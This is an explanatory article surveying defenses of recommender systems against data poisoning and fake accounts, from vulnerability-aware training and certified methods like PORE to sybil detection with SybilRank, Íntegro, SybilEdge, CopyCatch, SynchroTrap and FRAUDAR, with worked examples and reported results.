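Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for the users who need protection in *Improving the Shortest Plank*. They attacked recommenders trained on Gowalla check-ins and recorded, at ten points during training, which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never did, and almost none did every time. The attacks were more likely to affect users whose histories the model fitted closely. A model that captures fine patterns in someone's history can also pick up the false links that fake profiles create.

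Vulnerability-aware training therefore allows larger shifts for users with a low training loss. The table shows results for matrix factorization on Gowalla with an attack size of 1 percent. The targets were five unpopular places that appeared on nobody's list before the attack.

| Defense | Accuracy without attack (hit ratio at 20) | Target hit ratio at 50, bandwagon | Target hit ratio at 50, Huang and colleagues' attack | Target hit ratio at 50, Tang and colleagues' attack |
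|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 0.120% | 0.201% | 0.246% |
| GraphRfi | 10.4% | 0.154% | 0.174% | 0.206% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 13.1% | 0.184% | 0.034% | 0.261% |
| Vulnerability-aware training | 13.4% | 0.101% | 0.028% | 0.103% |

Vulnerability-aware training improved accuracy here, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. Against Tang and colleagues' attack, it reduced the average target's audience from about 73 users to 31. On Yelp data, with the graph recommender LightGCN, it cut the same attack's hit ratio from 1.76 to 0.93 percent, so about half the attack's effect remained. The 21.5 percent reduction that the paper highlights is relative to the best competing defense, not to an undefended model.

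Ordinary adversarial training was less dependable. On Gowalla, it made bandwagon profiles more effective, although the paper describes adversarial training as consistently stable.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted Huang and colleagues' attack to their defense, but its hit ratio rose only from 0.028 to 0.033 percent. They couldn't adapt Tang and colleagues' attack, the strongest in the table, because it depends too closely on the model's loss function.

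*Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach, adversarial poisoning training, in which the operator adds its own fake users, designed to make the model more robust. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested its new attack on MovieLens 1M against this defense, the principal-component detector and PamaCF. PamaCF, introduced by Zhang, Cao and colleagues in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, adjusts the shift to the size of each user's vector. All three defenses weakened the attack, but it still achieved higher hit ratios than earlier attacks did.

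### Detecting and recommending in one model

A detector normally makes a yes-or-no decision before training. GraphRfi, published in 2020, instead trains a detector and a recommender together. If the detector thinks user $u$ is genuine with probability $g_u$, the recommender can minimize

$$\sum_u g_u\sum_i\left(r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i}\right)^2$$

so that a suspicious user counts for less without disappearing from the data. The detector needs labeled examples, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on random profiles. It then gave little protection against the other attacks in the table, and accuracy fell by 8 percent in relative terms. On Yelp, with LightGCN, it reduced the hit ratio of Tang and colleagues' attack only from 1.76 to 1.60 percent.

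*Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) attributes GraphRfi's weakness to its dependence on labels, since an operator can rarely be sure which accounts are genuine. It presents MetaC, an attack that defeats GraphRfi, and a replacement detector that treats the labels as uncertain.

In *Trust-GRS* (2025), Mu, Liu and colleagues used no labels. They found that graph recommenders learn fake profiles faster than genuine ones, probably because the fakes resemble one another. In a test on the review site Douban, the 0.5 percent of the data with the lowest loss after five rounds of training was entirely fake, and the lowest 5 percent was 81 percent fake. Simply deleting low-loss data left some fakes in place and, at the highest deletion rate, cut recommendation quality by 41 percent.

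This finding conflicts with the assumption behind capped losses that fake ratings fit the model badly. A single fake rating of 5 may fit badly when everyone else dislikes the film, but a large group of similar fake profiles creates a pattern that the model can learn easily.

Trust-GRS uses the 0.5 percent of users with the lowest early loss only as a starting point. It treats items that many of them share as suspected targets, then scores every user based on how many suspected targets they have interacted with. The recommender gives suspicious users and items less weight when it computes its vectors.

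Mu and colleagues' defense reduced the target items' hit ratio to zero in every main test at an attack size of 5 percent. The tests covered twelve attacks on LightGCN and two on contrastive recommenders. Without a defense, the hit ratio reached 9.5 percent. Stopping the strongest attacks required a lower threshold for calling an item suspicious, and lowering it further cut recommendation quality by up to 31 percent.

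The targets had no hits before the attack, so the tests don't show whether a suspected item with genuine fans would keep its place in the recommendations. If it wouldn't, a seller could send fake users to a rival's product to make it look suspicious. Mu and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to evade their method, but they suggest that attackers could smooth out the differences it relies on. The fake users in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* already scatter among genuine users instead of forming tight clusters.

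### The influence limiter

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a limit that doesn't require the system to recognize fake users. Under their proposal, described in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, each account must earn influence by improving the system's predictions for a particular user.

Suppose the prediction is $q_0$ before account $j$ rates an item and would be $q_1$ if the system took the rating fully into account. One way to write the rule is

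$$\tilde q=(1-\beta_j)\,q_0+\beta_j\,q_1,\qquad \beta_j=\min(1,R_j)$$

where $\tilde q$ is the prediction the system uses and $R_j$ is the account's reputation. When the user later rates the item, the system updates the reputation:

$$R_j\leftarrow R_j+\beta_j\left[L(q_0)-L(q_1)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the prediction's error on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating can lower an account's reputation by at most $\beta_j$, which never exceeds that reputation, so the reputation can't fall below zero. Every account starts with a reputation of $c/n$ and can therefore do at most that much net damage. With $n$ fake accounts, an attacker can do at most $c$ net damage in total, however many honest users there are.

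This guarantee slows down honest newcomers. Suppose the operator wants to limit 1,000 fake accounts to a total of 10 units of damage, so each account starts with a reputation of 0.01. An honest newcomer whose ratings would each reduce the error by 0.2 multiplies her reputation by 1.2 with each rating, so she needs 26 ratings to gain full influence. If the operator prepares for 100,000 fake accounts, she needs 51. For $n$ fake accounts and a damage limit of $c$, the delay grows with $\log(n/c)$, and so does the amount of useful information the system discards from each genuine rater.

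Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater, because a random guesser can look like an informed rater until the system has seen many ratings. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore all ratings, including genuine ones.

In practice, raters may take too long to gain full influence. Few of the Yelp and Amazon users that Shrestha and colleagues studied had rated enough items to do so. The system also cannot assess a rater until the user receiving the recommendations has rated the same item.

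The guarantee covers only net damage across all items, so an attacker can have fake accounts build a reputation by rating ordinary films usefully, then use that reputation to promote a particular film. It also covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. A false rating may change how the system interprets later ratings, a problem Resnick and Sami left open.

### A bound for linear recommenders

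Van Roy and Yan's *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) asks which existing algorithms already limit manipulation. It considers recommenders that assign a probability to each possible rating, given the user's earlier ratings. In a linear recommender, training on a mixture of two groups of profiles gives the same mixture of the two groups' probabilities. If a share $r$ of the profiles is fake, the probability of any sequence of ratings $x$ is

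$$P(x)=(1-r)P_H(x)+rP_F(x)\ge(1-r)P_H(x)$$

where $P_H$ comes from the honest profiles and $P_F$ from the fake ones. Whatever the attacker writes, the model still gives every honest pattern at least $1-r$ times its original probability. It follows that over $n$ ratings by honest users, the root-mean-square change in the predicted probability of a given rating is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

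If 10 percent of the profiles are fake, this is 7.3 percentage points over 10 ratings and 3.6 over 40. The effect shrinks because each new rating helps the system identify which profiles predict the user well. A fake profile can keep its influence only if its predictions are mostly accurate. A nearest-neighbor system lacks this protection because similar fake profiles can fill the whole neighborhood. The published version, *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, reports that common nearest-neighbor algorithms can be highly susceptible to manipulation.

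The same limits hold with high probability for a wider class of "asymptotically linear" algorithms, provided that honest users and attackers each draw their ratings from a fixed distribution and the system has enough data. But the bound is an average over a user's ratings, so if the attacker concentrates the whole effect on one of them, the limit for that rating is 23 percentage points. New users get the least protection because they have rated few items.

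### DSybil

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, limits how many bad recommendations a user receives. It gives each voter a weight, which rises when the voter helps the user find something good and falls when the voter recommends something bad. If at most $M$ fake accounts vote for any one item, the user receives at most on the order of $D\log M$ bad recommendations. Here $D$ is roughly the number of honest voters with the user's tastes that it takes to cover a large share of the good items with their votes.

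The logarithm appears because a helpful voter's weight grows by a constant factor with each good vote, as reputation does in the influence limiter. After enough good votes, one honest voter can outweigh many fake accounts. Yu and colleagues rely on a few people casting a large share of honest votes, which keeps $D$ small. The system also stops rewarding votes for an item that already has enough trusted support. Otherwise, fake accounts could gain weight by voting for items already known to be good.

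DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time. This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's result because the bound still grows with the number of fake accounts that vote for one item. To get this protection, users have to try some bad recommendations and report them. DSybil helps users less when few active voters share their tastes.

Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) offers a related guarantee for users deciding whether to interact with one another. The worst-case loss per user doesn't depend on the number of users, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

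### PORE

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives any recommendation algorithm a guaranteed limit on the damage fake users can do. It trains many copies of the algorithm, each on a small random sample of users. Each copy recommends items to the users in its sample, and each user receives the items that the most copies recommended to them. A small sample often contains no fake users, so many of the copies are unaffected by them.

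Suppose a site has ten genuine users, including Ana, and each sample contains two people. Ana appears in nine of the possible samples. The model recommends film A in five of them, film B in three, and film C in one, so she sees film A. A single fake user adds only one sample that includes Ana. Even if the model recommends film B in that sample, film A still wins by five to four. Two fake users could produce a tie, so PORE guarantees film A against one fake user but not two.

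Larger samples weaken the guarantee. With three people per sample, Ana appears in 36 clean samples, and one fake user adds nine more. If the clean votes split in the same proportions, film A has 20 votes and film B has 12. The nine new votes could put film B ahead, 21 to 20.

For longer lists, PORE certifies how many of the recommended items belong to a chosen set, such as items the user is known to like. To push several of these items off the list, the attacker has to divide the contaminated votes among several replacements. Because PORE accounts for this, its guarantee is much stronger than that of an earlier method adapted from classifiers, which guaranteed nothing against even one fake user on MovieLens 10M.

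PORE did not consistently reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On MovieLens 1M, the share of top-ten recommendations that matched films users had rated fell from 27.0 to 26.3 percent for an item-based algorithm but rose from 32.4 to 36.3 percent for one trained with the pairwise ranking loss. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the standard setup trained 100,000 models. Jia and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 for MovieLens 10M.

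The guarantee also covers only small attacks. On MovieLens 100K, each standard sample contains 200 of the 943 users. Ten fake users, an attack size of about 1 percent, would contaminate 90 percent of the samples that include Ana. PORE's formula could then guarantee even one item on her top-ten list only if that item had at least 96 percent of her clean votes. With samples of 50 users, ten fakes would contaminate only 41 percent, but each model would learn from much less data. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting how many items each account can rate might allow stronger guarantees, since their proof assumes every fake user can rate the whole catalog.

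PORE guarantees that good items stay on the list, but not that a promoted item stays off it. Even if nine of Ana's ten recommendations are safe, an attacker can still put the promoted item in the tenth place. Jia and colleagues left open how to limit the number of genuine users who see a promoted item.

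## Finding sybil accounts through the social graph

PORE, DSybil and the influence limiter all protect users less well as the number of fake accounts grows, so an operator also needs to limit how many accounts one person can run. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the problem its name, argues that this is practically impossible in a large open network unless a trusted authority vouches for people's identities.

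Without such an authority, participants can test a new account themselves or let accounts they have already accepted vouch for it. A direct test demands something that one computer can't do for two accounts at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. If the tests take place at different times, one computer can pass them one after another for any number of accounts. Vouching also fails, because if ten accepted accounts are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls ten can admit any number of others.

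Without a central authority, preventing sybil accounts would require participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to be tested at the same time, and each newcomer to be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic. A shopping site has a central operator, but it faces the same problem if it opens an account for anyone with an email address.

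### Counting links to genuine users

Fake accounts can befriend each other freely, but a friendship with a genuine user requires that user's consent. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), first presented in 2006, is a defense based on this difference. Yu and colleagues call a friendship between a sybil account and a genuine user an attack edge. An attacker who can win only 50 such friendships has 50 attack edges, whether the attacker runs a hundred accounts or a million. The sybil accounts can therefore form a large group with few connections to genuine users.

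Random walks, which some recommenders use to rank items, can also reveal such a narrow connection. Here each step goes from an account to a randomly chosen friend. In almost any connected network, after enough steps, the probability that the walk is at account $v$ is close to

$$\frac{d_v}{2m}$$

wherever it started. Here $d_v$ is the account's number of friends and $m$ is the total number of friendships. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. A network is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of users.

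A short walk that starts at a random genuine user rarely reaches the sybils. If there are $n$ genuine users and $g$ attack links, a walk of $l$ steps crosses an attack link with probability at most $gl/n$. With a million genuine users, 1,000 attack links and 20 steps, this bound is 2 percent.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

In SybilGuard, a genuine user accepts another account if random routes from the two accounts meet. A random route is a walk through the social graph in which each account sets in advance which link the route will leave by, depending on the link it arrived on. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on.

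The routes must be long enough for two genuine users' routes to meet. In a network of a million users, each route is about 2,000 steps long. Two random samples of 2,000 accounts from a million share at least one account 98 percent of the time.

A sybil's route has to cross an attack link to meet a route that stays among genuine users. All routes that cross the same attack link follow the same path afterward and differ only in how many steps they have left, so at most about 2,000 different routes can emerge from it. Each route can register only one account, so each attack link lets in at most about 2,000 sybils.

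*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced the long routes with many short ones and compared where they end. Short routes are less likely to cross an attack link, and fewer different routes can emerge from each such link. The table compares the two methods in a simulated network of a million genuine users.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils accepted per attack link, in general | order of $\sqrt n\log n$ | order of $\log n$ |
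| Sybils accepted per attack link, in the simulation | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack links at which the guarantee ends | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack links needed for sybils to outnumber genuine users | 500 | nearly 100,000 |

An attacker would need about five attack links to get the 10,000 fake accounts of a 1 percent attack past SybilGuard in this network, and about 1,000 to get them past SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also proved that SybilLimit's bound is within a factor of $\log n$ of the best possible for any defense based on mixing time.

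Both guarantees require a fast-mixing network. In data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, 10 to 20 steps were enough for good mixing. SybilGuard also assumes that a link means real trust, as between colleagues or relatives, but friendships on social media often involve much less trust. The paper suggests that each user keep to about 30 links.

### SybilRank

SybilGuard and SybilLimit work in peer-to-peer networks, where nobody can see the whole graph. The operator of a social network can see it, so Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed a simpler method called SybilRank. The operator gives some "trust" to a few accounts that staff have confirmed as genuine. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

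$$T_{k+1}(v)=\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{T_k(u)}{d_u}$$

where $T_k(v)$ is account $v$'s trust after $k$ steps, and $N(v)$ is the set of its friends. The process stops after about $\log_2 n$ steps. The operator then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and inspects the accounts with the lowest scores.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev are all friends with one another, and so are four fake accounts. Dev has also accepted a friend request from Fake 1. The operator knows that Ana is genuine and gives her 1,000 units of trust. With eight accounts, the process takes three steps.

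| Account | Friends | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 306 | 185 | 62 |
| Ben and Cara, each | 3 | 0 | 333 | 194 | 222 | 74 |
| Dev | 4 | 0 | 333 | 222 | 252 | 63 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 56 | 14 |
| Fakes 2 to 4, each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 7 |

All the trust that reaches the fakes must pass through Dev, who gives Fake 1 only a quarter of what he has at each step. If the process ran indefinitely, the trust would spread evenly over all the links, and every account would score about 38. Stopping early preserves the difference in scores between genuine and fake accounts. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends prevents fake accounts from ranking higher just because they have many friends, and genuine users from ranking lower because they have few.

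If attack links form at random in a fast-mixing network, SybilRank places at most on the order of $g\log n$ sybils above genuine users. This matches SybilLimit's bound, but SybilRank needs much less computation.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the friendship graph of Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, with 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships. Tuenti's staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They then checked a random sample of 100 accounts from each group of 50,000, starting at the bottom. Based on these samples, about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake. Higher in the ranking, the share fell to about 50 percent and then to about 10 percent.

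By comparison, only about 5 percent of the accounts Tuenti inspected after user reports were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with SybilRank, but would need 10,300 hours using reports. These results show that SybilRank made inspections far more productive, but Tuenti kept the share of its fakes that SybilRank found confidential.

### Genuine users in separate communities

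*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods all work in much the same way, ranking accounts by how well they connect to a trusted account. In a test network with two communities of 256 users, all four methods ranked the trusted account's community first but ordered accounts differently within each community. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected sybils about as well as the specialized methods.

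The methods can therefore mistake genuine users in a separate community for sybils. Viswanath and colleagues tested this on a network of 512 genuine users, to which they attached 256 sybils through 40 attack links. They gradually rearranged the genuine users' friendships into two communities, until only five links connected the two groups. The methods' accuracy fell almost to that of random guessing. Across eight real networks, accuracy was also lower where the division into communities was stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. Attackers could evade detection even better by placing their links close to the trusted account.

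SybilRank partly solves this problem by starting from trusted accounts in many communities. At Tuenti, staff checked four accounts in each community. In a simulation with five loosely connected communities, spreading the trusted accounts among them improved detection. Small communities without a trusted account and genuine newcomers with few friends could still rank low. Cao and colleagues therefore left very new accounts out of the ranking.

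### Sybils with many genuine friends

A more serious objection is that fake accounts may easily befriend genuine users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 sybil accounts banned by Renren, then China's largest social network. Between 70 and 80 percent had no sybil friends. The largest connected group contained 63,541 sybils, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to genuine users.

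That is about 155 attack links per sybil. SybilLimit's bound of about ten sybils per attack link would let in 1,550 times as many sybils as the group contained, so the bound offers no protection. Most of the links between sybils also seemed accidental. Attackers used software that sent friend requests to popular users, some of whom were other sybils.

In the small graph, the ranking fails if each of the four fakes befriends a different genuine user, so that every account has four friends. After three steps, Fake 1, now Ana's friend, ties with Ben, Cara and Dev for the highest score. The other three fakes tie with Ana for the lowest, although she is the account the operator trusted at the start.

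Cao and colleagues replied that Tuenti was invitation-only, so each new fake account had at least a link to whoever had invited it. They found that fakes there did befriend one another. They also pointed out that SybilRank doesn't require sybils to form a close group, only to have few attack links, though the limit on attack links is the condition that the Renren sybils violated most clearly.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they examined fakes caught in different ways, and neither sample shows what a typical fake account looked like. SybilRank finds accounts with few genuine friends. About 100,000 of the Renren accounts came from a detector that flagged accounts with frequent friend requests, many rejections, and friends who didn't know one another. That detector would tend to catch accounts that approached many strangers.

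### Íntegro and the people who accept fakes

In the Renren data, recipients accepted 79 percent of genuine users' friend requests but only 26 percent of sybils', so a low acceptance rate can also help identify sybils. In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) studied the people who accept fake accounts' requests, whom they call victims. Attackers can easily change a fake account's profile but don't control a victim's, so Íntegro predicts which genuine users are likely to be victims from features such as their number of friends and how long they have been members.

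It then reduces the weight of every link to a likely victim. If $p_u$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ is a victim, the link between $u$ and $v$ has weight

$$w_{u,v}=\min\left\{1,\;2\left(1-\max(p_u,p_v)\right)\right\}$$

and accounts pass on trust in proportion to these weights. A victim probability of 0.95 reduces a link's weight to 0.1, while probabilities of 0.5 or less leave it at 1. In the original small graph, suppose Dev's probability is 0.95 and everyone else's is below 0.5. He would receive 48 units from Ana in the first step instead of 333, and pass only 5 to Fake 1 in the second instead of 83. The bound on high-ranking sybils now depends on the total weight of the attack links instead of their number.

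The predictions don't have to be very accurate. At Tuenti, their AUC was 0.76, where 0.5 is random guessing. In a simulation with about 35,000 attack links, SybilRank's AUC for separating genuine users from fakes fell to around 0.7, while Íntegro's stayed above 0.92.

Boshmaf and colleagues also compared the methods on Tuenti's active users in February 2014. Of the 20,000 accounts each method ranked lowest, 95 percent were fake for Íntegro and 43 percent for SybilRank, based on samples of 100 accounts. In 2011, nearly all of the 50,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were fake. SybilRank may have done worse in 2014 because Tuenti had already removed the fakes that were easiest to detect, or because attackers had learned to make more friends. Some of the fakes that SybilRank ranked too high in 2014 had more than 300 friends, compared with an average of 254 for all users.

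Both methods still did poorly when fakes befriended the trusted accounts directly. The methods also left out people who had joined within the previous 30 days, which gives a new fake account a month to act.

### SybilEdge and new accounts

*Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) introduced SybilEdge, a method for detecting fake accounts that are less than a week old or have fewer than 50 friend requests. Facebook disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them within minutes of creation. The fake accounts that remained and made friends were still about 5 percent of monthly active users.

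Facebook knew with high confidence whether most of its established users were genuine, so it could measure how each person responds to friend requests from fake and genuine accounts. Some people accept everyone, while others are eight times as likely to accept a genuine user as a fake one. Fake and genuine accounts also tend to send requests to different people.

SybilEdge combines these signals with Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of new accounts is fake, the odds that a particular account is fake are

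$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j}\frac{r_j^{F}}{r_j^{G}}\cdot\frac{a_j^{F}}{a_j^{G}}$$

where the product covers everyone to whom the account has sent a request. The first ratio compares how likely fake ($F$) and genuine ($G$) accounts are to choose person $j$. The second compares how likely $j$ is to give the observed response, an acceptance or a rejection, to each kind of account. If Facebook has little data about $j$, the method moves both ratios closer to 1.

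Suppose 5 percent of new accounts are fake, so the odds that an account is fake start at 1 to 19. An account sends requests to three people whom fakes choose twice as often as genuine users do, and all three reject it. Each of them rejects 80 percent of fakes and 40 percent of genuine users. Each rejected request then multiplies the odds by four, a factor of two for the choice of person and two for the rejection, which raises the probability that the account is fake from 5 to 77 percent. If the three people accepted everyone, their responses wouldn't change the odds, so a fake account can't make itself look more genuine by collecting friends who never refuse.

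In an offline test on one week's new Facebook users, SybilEdge reached an AUC of 0.91 for accounts that had sent more than 15 friend requests. Using only the responses, without the choice of recipients, reduced the AUC to 0.80. An account's overall rejection rate, which had worked well on Renren, usually gave an AUC below 0.7. Many fake accounts on Facebook were rarely rejected, so whom they approached and who rejected them mattered more than how often they were rejected.

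The test used labels from Facebook's other detectors, so fakes that those detectors missed would have counted as genuine. Many of the genuine users SybilEdge wrongly flagged had sent large numbers of unwanted requests. *Friend or Faux* treats these errors as useful, but closing such accounts for being fake would still be wrong. The method also depends on millions of reliable labels, which a small site doesn't have.

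Later methods also rely less on the assumption that linked accounts are usually of the same kind. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, cites SybilHP, which adapts this assumption in networks with one-way links, and SybilHunter, which combines the graph with users' behavior.

### Feeds that don't depend on friendship

Attackers on Facebook or Tuenti need to befriend real users because, as Boshmaf and colleagues explain, an isolated fake account can't promote content to most users. Many recommenders don't require such connections. X can show a small account's post to strangers, and accounts with no friends can supply likes that help the post reach them. Fake reviewers on a shopping site don't need friends either.

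On these services, a lack of friends is weak evidence that an account is fake, since many genuine users only watch videos or buy things. SybilRank can't rank an account that has no links to the rest of the graph, and SybilEdge has no data on an account that never sends a friend request. Follower networks provide more links, but anyone can follow a celebrity without their consent, so a fake account's follow isn't evidence that the celebrity trusts it. Operators of follower networks therefore have to rely more on identity checks and other evidence, such as accounts that act at the same time.

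## Finding sybil accounts through behavior and identity checks

Even an account with no friends has to act to promote something, and the platform can compare its actions with those of other accounts. Accounts take effort to create or hijack, so a seller of fake engagement reuses them for many customers, who usually want their likes or followers by a deadline. The accounts therefore tend to act on the same things at about the same times, which researchers call lockstep behavior.

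### Groups that like the same Pages

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, describe a system that Facebook used to find lockstep likes of Pages, the profiles of businesses and public figures. It looks for at least $n$ users who have all liked the same $m$ or more Pages, with

$$|t_{u,p}-c_p|\le\Delta$$

for every user $u$ and Page $p$ in the group. Here $t_{u,p}$ is the time of the like, and $c_p$ is the middle of a time window for that Page. Each Page has its own window, so the accounts can't clear their record by waiting between customers. A looser version also catches users who match on most of the Pages.

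Finding all such groups exactly would take too long, so CopyCatch starts from many randomly chosen likes. For each one, it moves the time windows to capture more users, swaps in Pages that more of those users liked, and repeats.

Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could use every account to like four of the customers' Pages, but only 19 accounts to like each of the other 96 in the same week. That gives 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. A better schedule might yield more, and finding the best one involves a problem in graph theory that has been open since 1951.

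Facebook's staff investigated 22 of the groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found deceitful likes in all of them. Five groups came from fake accounts, thirteen from malicious browser extensions, and the rest from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Many of the accounts therefore belonged to real people who may not have known about the likes. Facebook let them keep their accounts but removed some of their recent likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month.

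### Measuring how similar two accounts are

SynchroTrap extends the idea to actions that people repeat, such as logging in. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe each action by its account, its time and an object, which may be the Page liked or the IP address used. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of accounts $u$ and $v$ is

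$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{M}{A_u+A_v-M}$$

where $A_u$ and $A_v$ are their numbers of actions and $M$ is the number of matches.

Suppose one account follows ten Instagram profiles in a week, another follows twelve, and eight of these actions match. Their similarity is $8/14=0.57$. Two genuine fans who each follow ten profiles and match once have a similarity of $1/19=0.05$. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. Two accounts can therefore be in the same group just because both resemble a third. Facebook acted only on large groups, after finding that almost all members of groups with more than 200 accounts were malicious.

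The table shows the results for August 2013. Facebook's security team estimated precision by inspecting random samples.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Missed by Facebook's other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | no earlier system |
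| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | no earlier system |

SynchroTrap also caught accounts that looked well connected, including some that uploaded spam photos and ranked high in SybilRank. The study doesn't report how many lockstep accounts SynchroTrap missed.

An attacker can evade a short matching window by spreading out the accounts' likes. If two accounts like the same ten Pages at random times during a week, the chance that they like any given Page within an hour of each other is only 1.2 percent, so their similarity will usually be zero. A wider window would catch them but would also match more genuine fans. Cao and colleagues argue that delays cost attackers money because customers set deadlines.

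They also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object without being caught, but it is too high to matter. For a week divided into one-hour windows, it is $\binom{168}{84}$, or about $2\times10^{49}$ accounts. The deployment figures are much better evidence that the method works.

### Camouflage and dense blocks

Fake accounts can also hide by following celebrities or reviewing popular products, as genuine users do. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that this camouflage doesn't weaken. It ignores timing and looks for a set $S$ of accounts and objects with unusually many links between them, using the score

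$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)}$$

The sum covers links inside the set, and $d_j$ is the total number of links to object $j$, so a link to a popular object counts for less.

Suppose 50 fake accounts follow the same 20 customers, who have no other followers. Together they form a set of 70 accounts with 1,000 links and a score of 3.6. If every fake account also follows 100 celebrities, the score does not change, because those links lead outside the set. Giving each customer 50 genuine followers lowers the score only slightly, to 3.1.

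FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the account or object that contributes least, and returns the highest-scoring set it finds along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set's score, $\hat g$, is at least half the highest possible score, so no block can score more than $2\hat g$. If fake links make up at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's links, a block of $m$ fake accounts and $n$ customers can contain at most

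$$2(m+n)\,\hat g\,\log\left(\frac m\lambda+5\right)$$

fake links. For TripAdvisor data, with $\lambda$ set to one half, 50 fake accounts reviewing 100 to 1,000 products would have to leave more than 98 percent of the possible reviews unwritten. That is less than one fake review per product on average. The limit was loosest on Amazon data.

The proof doesn't guarantee that FRAUDAR returns the attacker's block, since a dense group of genuine fans may score higher. The proof also offers little protection against someone with a single target. If 1,000 fake accounts have only one book in common, the block has 1,000 links and 1,001 members, so it has less than one link per member however many accounts the attacker adds. CopyCatch has the same weakness because it requires several shared Pages. Both methods are better at catching sellers with many customers than an author promoting one book, unless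 the author's accounts also share filler items.

FRAUDAR needs only a list of who follows whom, so outsiders can run it on public data. On a 2009 copy of Twitter's follower graph, it found a group of 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68 percent of the possible follows between the two groups present. Hooi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. Among the flagged followers, 57 percent looked fraudulent or were no longer active, compared with 12 percent of random users and 25 percent of users with similar follower counts.

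FRAUDAR had clearly found something suspicious, but the check found no evidence against the other 43 percent. Some may have been well-disguised fakes and others genuine users. Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017) acknowledged in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* that methods based on average density tend to include too many genuine accounts. A public detector's flag on a single account is therefore weak evidence that the account is fake.

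### Judging an account by its surroundings

An attacker can easily change what a fake account does, but has less control over the people and things connected to it. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification, or DEC (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), uses these connections to detect fake accounts. It links each account to its friends, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses, then to whatever those are linked to. It summarizes the neighbors' properties as averages, percentiles and similar figures, which gives more than 20,000 features per account. One feature might be the average age of the accounts that use the same device. An account with no friends still has a device and an IP address, so DEC can assess it even though SybilRank can't rank it.

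DEC leaves out the account's own properties. An experimental spam detector that included them learned to rely on whether a user had posted a link, and flagged almost everyone who had.

With so many features, the model needs more examples than people can label. Facebook first trained a neural network on millions of accounts labeled by simple rules and user reports. When these labels marked an account as abusive, they were right 90 to 95 percent of the time. The network reduced each account's features to 32 numbers, and Facebook trained a second model on those numbers using 240,000 accounts that its staff had labeled.

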